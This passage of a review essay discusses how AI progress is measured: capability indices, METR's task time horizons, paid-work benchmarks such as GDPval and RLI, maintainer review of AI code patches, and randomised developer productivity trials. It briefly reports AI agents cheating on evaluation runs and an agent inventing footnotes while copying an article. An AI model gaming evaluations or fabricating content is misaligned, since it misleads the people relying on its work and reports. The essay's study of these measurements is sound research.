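This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only ten models, a rank correlation of 0.67 for one occupation is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations helps less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in all of them. Wan and colleagues also left out some of the most expensive frontier models to save money, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

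The rankings varied little from one activity to another, which is consistent with Zhu's single factor. The model gpt-oss-120b led in 35 of the 37 activities that had a clear winner, ahead of models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have been the best at answering these requests, but an AI judge may also give higher scores to a certain style of answer, which would affect the rankings in every activity.

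### Predicted savings and actual use

Wan and colleagues also estimated how much time AI could save on each task. A simulated worker split the task into steps, then estimated how long each step takes and how much a chatbot would shorten it. This was more cautious than the usual method, in which an AI model or a person rates a whole task against a list of AI capabilities. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the usual method gave a saving of 80% to 100%, while the step-by-step method gave 0% to 25%, partly because a chatbot without access to the restaurant's systems would help little with updating the waiting list.

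By this estimate, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. Wan and colleagues then compared the predictions with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Of the 7,159 tasks with predicted time savings of at least a quarter, 79% had little or no recorded use.

The prediction was somewhat related to use. Of the tasks people used Claude for, 73% had predicted savings of at least a quarter, compared with roughly 40% of all tasks. But the prediction would have been a poor guide to how much people were using AI, since they hardly used it for about four in five of the tasks with predicted savings that large.

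Slow adoption could explain the gap, as could errors in the estimates, which an AI model generated for a hypothetical worker without any timings of real ones. Some of the missing use may also have happened on other companies' chatbots. If adoption is slow, use should eventually catch up with the predictions, but if the estimates are too high, it won't.

### What a table of scores can settle

Studies of score tables are good for finding redundant benchmarks and inconsistent scores. If scores on eleven benchmarks already predict the score on a twelfth, running the twelfth adds little information, and the money might be better spent on a test of something new. If a model's coding score is far above what its other scores predict, the developer may have specialised in coding, or the test questions may have been in the model's training data, and either possibility is worth investigating.

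These checks fail when something affects scores on every benchmark. Suppose all developers start training on exam-style tasks, and every new model gains ten points on every benchmark without becoming more useful at work. The index would rise, and each benchmark would still predict the others. No analysis of the scores alone could distinguish this from real progress.

Evidence about usefulness has to come from outside the benchmarks. Zhu notes that even a benchmark that passed both of the study's tests might not predict performance on realistic professional work, and Wan and colleagues want researchers to test their measures against employment, wages and productivity. Epoch AI hopes that a point on its index might one day correspond to an amount of revenue. Until someone establishes such a link, a forecaster can use the index to predict next year's benchmark scores, but needs other evidence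 to predict how useful models with those scores will be.

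## Task length as a measure of progress

Benchmark scores and capability indices have no obvious meaning outside the tests behind them. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI in a more familiar unit, hours of skilled human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant in the real world.

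The measure is based on the observation that AI agents often have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together (METR's announcement of the paper, 2025). Longer tasks should therefore be harder for them, and METR found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

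METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If METR has no successful attempt for a task, a researcher usually estimates the length.

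Each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted success rate on a task that takes people time $t$. The fit finds two numbers for each model: $h$, its 50% time horizon, and $\beta$, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which $p$ = 0.8, which works out as

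$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A model with $h$ = 12 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, has an 80% horizon of 12 × 0.25^1.67, or about 1.2 hours. The curve also gives the model's predicted success rate on tasks of other lengths.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
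| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small error in measuring it makes a large difference to the estimated horizon. If this model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% rather than 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be nearly 17 hours.

The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, so the model may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length also refers to a single connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

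Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

### How the trend changed with the tasks

In March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at some date).

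METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024, the estimate fell from 109 days to 89.

Much of this change came from new estimates for old models.

| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks |
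|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4. Its horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks, which means a doubling every 6.2 months, and 61 times as long on the new tasks, which means a doubling every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it should have defined more precisely what kinds of task the suite is meant to represent.

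### The ceiling

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the new tasks were already nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours at least some of the time.

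The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom. With task length doubling every 131 days, that gap equals about 16 months of progress, enough for several generations of models. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

No task in the suite takes people longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on where a strong model's success rate drops below 50%. The shape of the fitted curve then depends heavily on the easier tasks, and better results on those tasks can lower the estimated horizon. In March 2026, a researcher at METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve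 could drop more steeply.

The same analysis tried several other changes, each of which seemed about as reasonable as the standard method.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different type of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
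| Correct for errors in the human times | Roughly 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

Most of these results stay inside the published interval, but nearly all are lower than the standard estimate of 12 hours, so that estimate was probably too high for this set of tasks. The 80% horizon tended to rise instead, and some of the alternative curves doubled it.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer. For a time, then, the measure didn't give outsiders the independent view of frontier models that it was supposed to provide.

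### The November 2026 update

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the trend METR first published. But it isn't evidence of a further acceleration, because measurements on the January 2026 tasks had already shown a doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024.

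Models did less well on tasks that require judgment and offer no quick way to check the answer. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, they designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to grade. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar." Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives these ratings but also reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The ratings are the better guide because they separate the newer models from the older ones.

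Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" do show improvement, but they are too coarse for calculating a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. This matters for forecasts of AI research, which involves a lot of hard-to-check judgment. METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

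METR also now has its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which became important in a dispute about whether progress had sped up in 2026. OpenAI had published the log-perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 13 of its models before the training that turns them into useful assistants. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

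Neither the MCI nor the Epoch Capabilities Index shows such a break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, the text they write while working through a problem. Getting better at this can raise a model's test results without making it much better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise says that large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, greatly increased capabilities but barely changed this measure.

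METR's explanation is only a hypothesis, but the disagreement between the measures shows how hard it is to detect an acceleration from one proxy. An observer who followed only text prediction would have concluded that progress at OpenAI had sped up enormously in early 2026, although neither index showed anything unusual.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that contamination makes the results hard to interpret. Most of METR's tasks come from a collection called HCAST. By Transformer's count, almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original study carried some risk of contamination, and about a third had solutions that could have been in models' training data. Models might then succeed on some tasks from memory and fail on others of the same length.

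METR reports a lower count for the January 2026 suite, where the instructions and solutions are public for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and about 15% of the whole suite. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, and some went up.

Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its 40% drop. Almost all of the drop came from five public machine learning tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench collection. Opus 4.6 solved one of them every time, for instance, while Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other problems of this type, in which a model has to make a program run better or faster. METR therefore thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

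This is fairly good evidence that copied answers don't explain the overall trend. If they did, removing the public tasks should have generally lowered the horizons of recent models. Models could still have benefited in subtler ways, since a private task can resemble something on the web.

### How long do the tasks really take people?

Transformer considers the human completion times a bigger problem than contamination, and METR agrees that these times are rough. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 were estimates. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

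Errors like these don't simply cancel out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR also thinks its times are generally too long for an expert who already knows the project, because its testers start each task without that knowledge. It compares them to new hires or freelancers.

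METR also makes an error in the other direction by averaging only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up and might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off by the typical difference between people, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

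The doubling time is much more stable. It moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. Suppose the horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, the horizon rises from two hours to 16, which is still three doublings.

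An error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. If METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its fastest testers, a task recorded as taking eight hours might take a typical expert 16, while the one-hour tasks were timed correctly. The horizon would then have risen from one hour to 16, doubling every three months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data and has asked METR for it.

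### Is human time a good measure of difficulty for AI?

Even if human times were measured perfectly, they would be an imperfect guide to what AI finds hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length were for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly increased with length. Outside that range, each doubling of human time made tasks harder by about the same amount. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

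A model's horizon could thus rise quickly through that range without an equally large gain in ability. This may explain some of the rapid growth from GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes to the roughly one hour that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025. But it can't explain the later rise from about one hour to 12 in the year up to Opus 4.6, when the horizon doubled every 3.3 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would have been five months.

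### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR accepts the criticism that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. In the original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs.

Tidiness makes a large difference even within software. In March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra pointed out that agents had already written a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work would take a person weeks or months, but the goal was extremely well specified. She thought agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on such projects. By contrast, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated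 horizons are tens of times longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's records of real research work.

### Order, rate and level

Time horizons are good at putting models in order if the suite still has tasks that the best models fail. The wide intervals make them look worse at this than they are. METR calculates each interval as if it had drawn a new set of tasks, but in practice the models face the same ones. Opus 4.5's interval runs from about 3 to 12 hours and overlaps with Opus 4.6's, yet there is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.6 is the stronger model. Among the six public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't solve every time, Opus 4.6 did better on five and tied on the other. (This comparison slightly favours Opus 4.6, since it leaves out the tasks where Opus 4.5 couldn't have done better.)

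Measurements of how fast task length is growing are useful but less reliable. Most errors in the human times have little effect on them, and every estimate since 2023 gives a doubling time of less than six months. The exact figure has ranged from about 3 to 5.5 months, depending on which tasks and years METR includes. Over a year, task length would grow 16-fold at the fast end of that range and 4.5-fold at the slow end.

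A steady trend on tasks of up to a week is also weak evidence about longer tasks. Moving from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the latest pace. But Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon applies to tasks of several weeks. One person has to debug a single error from start to finish, whereas a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If AI agents could divide projects equally well, an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size, and its horizon would jump from weeks to years with little further gain in ability.

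Cotra thinks splitting long projects into shorter tasks probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it, which would remove some of the length that comes from work a team can share.

The absolute level is the least reliable of the three. For Opus 4.6, the choice of tasks alone could change it severalfold, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a one-week horizon on software tasks could have a horizon of less than an hour in another occupation.

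## Tests on paid work and controlled trials

Because METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, some researchers have tested AI's usefulness more directly. They have given AI systems jobs that clients pay people to do, asked professionals to review the results, and timed people working with and without AI.

### Three benchmarks made from paid work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers the widest range of jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output and picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a finished product made by a human expert.

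Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with the human's, without being told which is which. At first, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders judged at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

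*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI mostly on work that clients bought. The team paid freelancers an average of $41 for copies of past projects, including the client's brief and the finished work. The 240 projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. On average, each took a person 29 hours and cost $633. Three graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

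The AI agent Manus had the first top score on RLI, at 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, nearly double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to July 2026 and gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days, filling each project's folders with an average of 166 files. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can only do by finding the right files. An AI judge checks each result against about four criteria, and the agent passes only if the result meets them all. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 checks. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at first, with 24.0%,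 and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30% by February 2026.

| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts, from their own work | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts, from acted-out projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 1 to 2 hours |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Short written answers |
| Grader | Human experts | Trained human graders | AI judge with a checklist |
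| First top score | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026, the best systems matched or beat professionals on about three quarters of GDPval tasks but failed 96% of RLI projects. The length of the RLI projects probably explains some of this gap, since models win less often on GDPval's longer tasks. But it can't explain all of it, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks and its scores are far below GDPval's.

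The kind of output matters more, since GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which suit language models, while most RLI projects need something that looks or sounds right. Mazeika and colleagues describe an agent that delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and drawings in which a house changed from one view to the next. Graders judged 46% of the AI products to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. The few successes included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

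APEX-Agents is difficult because the marking is strict and the folders include files irrelevant to the task. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task but met all of them only 24% of the time. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on another AI system, contrasts GDPval, which tests the quality of a finished product, with APEX-Agents, which tests sustained work under strict criteria.

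The APEX-Agents score also understates how much ordinary work an agent could do. The professionals who wrote the tasks could test their drafts on leading models and then make the tasks harder, so the tasks aren't a random sample of what bankers or lawyers do. But a score based on one attempt per task can overstate reliability. In eight attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once on 36.7% of tasks and every time on only 13.4%.

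GDPval is easier in one important respect because each request contains nearly everything the worker needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The test may also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham point out that about 5% of the tasks ask for work as of a date that has since passed, such as a forward-looking analysis of an energy market, and a model with web access can look up what happened.

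Finally, the scores depend on the software around the model. In the first RLI tests, agents had an hour per project and few of the programs they needed. The July 2026 tests gave them better tools, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to the tools and partly to better models. The three models tested in July scored between 6.3% and 15.8%, so the choice of model clearly mattered too. APEX-Agents has the same problem. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its APEX-Agents scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses more reasoning effort and a newer set of tools.

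### How much to trust the graders

GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, which is unsurprising when two products are close in quality and the experts also care about style and layout. A small lead on GDPval is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

RLI's graders agreed much more often, 94.4% of the time, but when almost every project fails, graders will agree often even if they can't recognise a good one. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex. RLI reliably showed that early agents failed nearly everything, but its graders will have harder decisions to make as scores rise.

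### Useful assistants and whole jobs

In their Epoch AI report, Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. They don't think high scores would mean AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. A worker normally has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, respond to feedback and keep the company's wider plans in mind. If models mastered these benchmarks, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

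Checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the review time, $w$ is the share of tasks on which the model beats the human, and $H$ is the time the expert would need alone. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so an expert using it would need 360 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it would make the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would need about 464 minutes, which is longer than working alone.

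By the same formula, a 60% win rate like GPT-5.2 Pro's would make the expert about 1.5 times as fast. Even a 100% win rate would make the expert only about 3.7 times as fast if reviews still took 109 minutes. Experts would probably get quicker at reviewing and would repair some bad work instead of starting again, so the formula underestimates the speedup. But it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing products as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

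Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is more critical of GDPval. It argues that models had matched experts on the benchmark while AI's economic effects stayed small, so GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator of automation. This is a little unfair, because GDPval was only four months old and a leading indicator is supposed to move before the effects it predicts. But the gap shows that matching experts on GDPval isn't enough to transform their jobs straight away.

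As an alternative, Epoch suggests that people try AI on their own work and repeat the test as models improve. One of its researchers did this with three tasks in early 2026. Claude Code rebuilt a web page for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but even after about forty comments from the researcher, it had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes. The researcher gave even odds that AI would manage the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028.

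These tests are more realistic than GDPval because the researcher needed the work, but one person's opinion of three tasks can't represent an occupation. If many people in the same job repeated the exercise every few months, their combined results would be much stronger evidence.

Newer models still fail many professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks with checkable results. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score, 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.6%. The difference is four tasks, too few to show which model is better.

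### Code that passes tests but fails review

Open-source software projects are a good place to compare automatic grading with human judgement because they already have both. Automatic tests check whether a change works, and maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project.

METR (2025) began by trying Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The code often lacked tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. The reviewers estimated that the four passing attempts would take 26 minutes each to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for people to do the original tasks. Starting from the model's code could therefore still have saved time.

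A larger comparison by METR (2026), published in March, used real maintainers and found that they would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for disagreement among maintainers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

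After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. OpenAI explains that a project's tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and may have tested details that other correct solutions don't share. This seems to have had little effect on METR's result. When maintainers looked at some patches that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 tasks.

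Forecasters need to know whether the gap is stable. If maintainers always accepted about half of what passed the tests, the test score would still show how fast models were improving. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that were the best at their release.

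An accept-or-reject decision can also hide progress. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Those patches need tidying, whereas a patch that fails the tests may need a new solution.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

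### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Even mergeable code doesn't show that AI saves time, since someone has to write the instructions, wait and check the answer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether AI saves time, run between February and June 2025.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own times and usually recorded their screens.

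Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers' time predictions for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6 both with and without AI), but they misjudged how much AI would help.

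METR asked the developers to list their tasks before the random assignment because AI can change how people divide up work and how much code they write. In the trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI. If the trial had measured productivity in lines of code, it would have found a large gain.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large, with more than a million lines of code on average, and depended on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. These conditions don't apply to all programming. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a simple web server much faster with AI, but this was a small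 new program with no history to learn.

The trial is good evidence about experienced developers using early-2025 tools on familiar projects. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the result a snapshot. The trial can't show how much the tools of late 2026 help, but the gap between what people believed and what happened is a lasting reason to be careful with surveys.

### Why the follow-up had no clear answer

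METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) reported the results in February. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals included zero.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

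Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 10%.

METR's data also support this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample but 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Both estimates cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit, so they can't show how much time AI would have saved on the ones they withheld.

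Tasks had also become harder to time. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how many minutes to count for each task. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable.

This failure is a particular problem in a gradual takeoff, because the trial becomes less accurate as AI becomes more useful. The more time AI saves, the less willing people are to give it up for half of their tasks, and the more researchers have to pay them to do so. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or trials in which each person uses AI for all of their tasks or none. The second design would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

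### Speed and value

Even a perfect measurement of time saved could mislead, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. In a survey published in May 2026, METR therefore asked technical workers separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to their team).

METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. Without AI, the website would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the academic has done 156 hours of work in 40, a speed-up of 3.9 times. But the academic would never have spent three weeks on that website. If the website is worth as much as six hours of ordinary work, the value of the week rises from 40 hours of ordinary work to 42, or 5%.

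The 349 respondents included engineers, researchers, academics and managers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, while their median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. They therefore reported a smaller gain in value than in speed, although value can in principle rise more than speed if AI lets people do important work they couldn't have attempted before.

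Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good as the old.

The survey answers are probably too high. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to.

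The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At around the same time, the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI let them finish tasks in 20% less time, which is the same as working 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually slower with AI. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong, but it is some reason to doubt their March 2025 estimate, the only one that overlaps with a trial.

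The survey may be more useful for tracking change. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by about the same factor each year, the trend could be right even though every figure is too high. But these answers all came from one survey, so the 2025 figure depends on memory. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecasts with their later answers.

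### What each design can establish, and how soon

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of paid work | Whether AI can do a self-contained task to a professional standard | Leaves out unclear goals, feedback and colleagues | Days or weeks for a new model, once the benchmark exists |
| Maintainers' review | Whether professionals would accept the result | Few reviewers, and no chance for the AI to revise | About six months after the newest model's release |
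| Randomised trial | Whether AI causes people to finish chosen tasks sooner | People withhold tasks or refuse to work without AI | About six months for METR's second trial |
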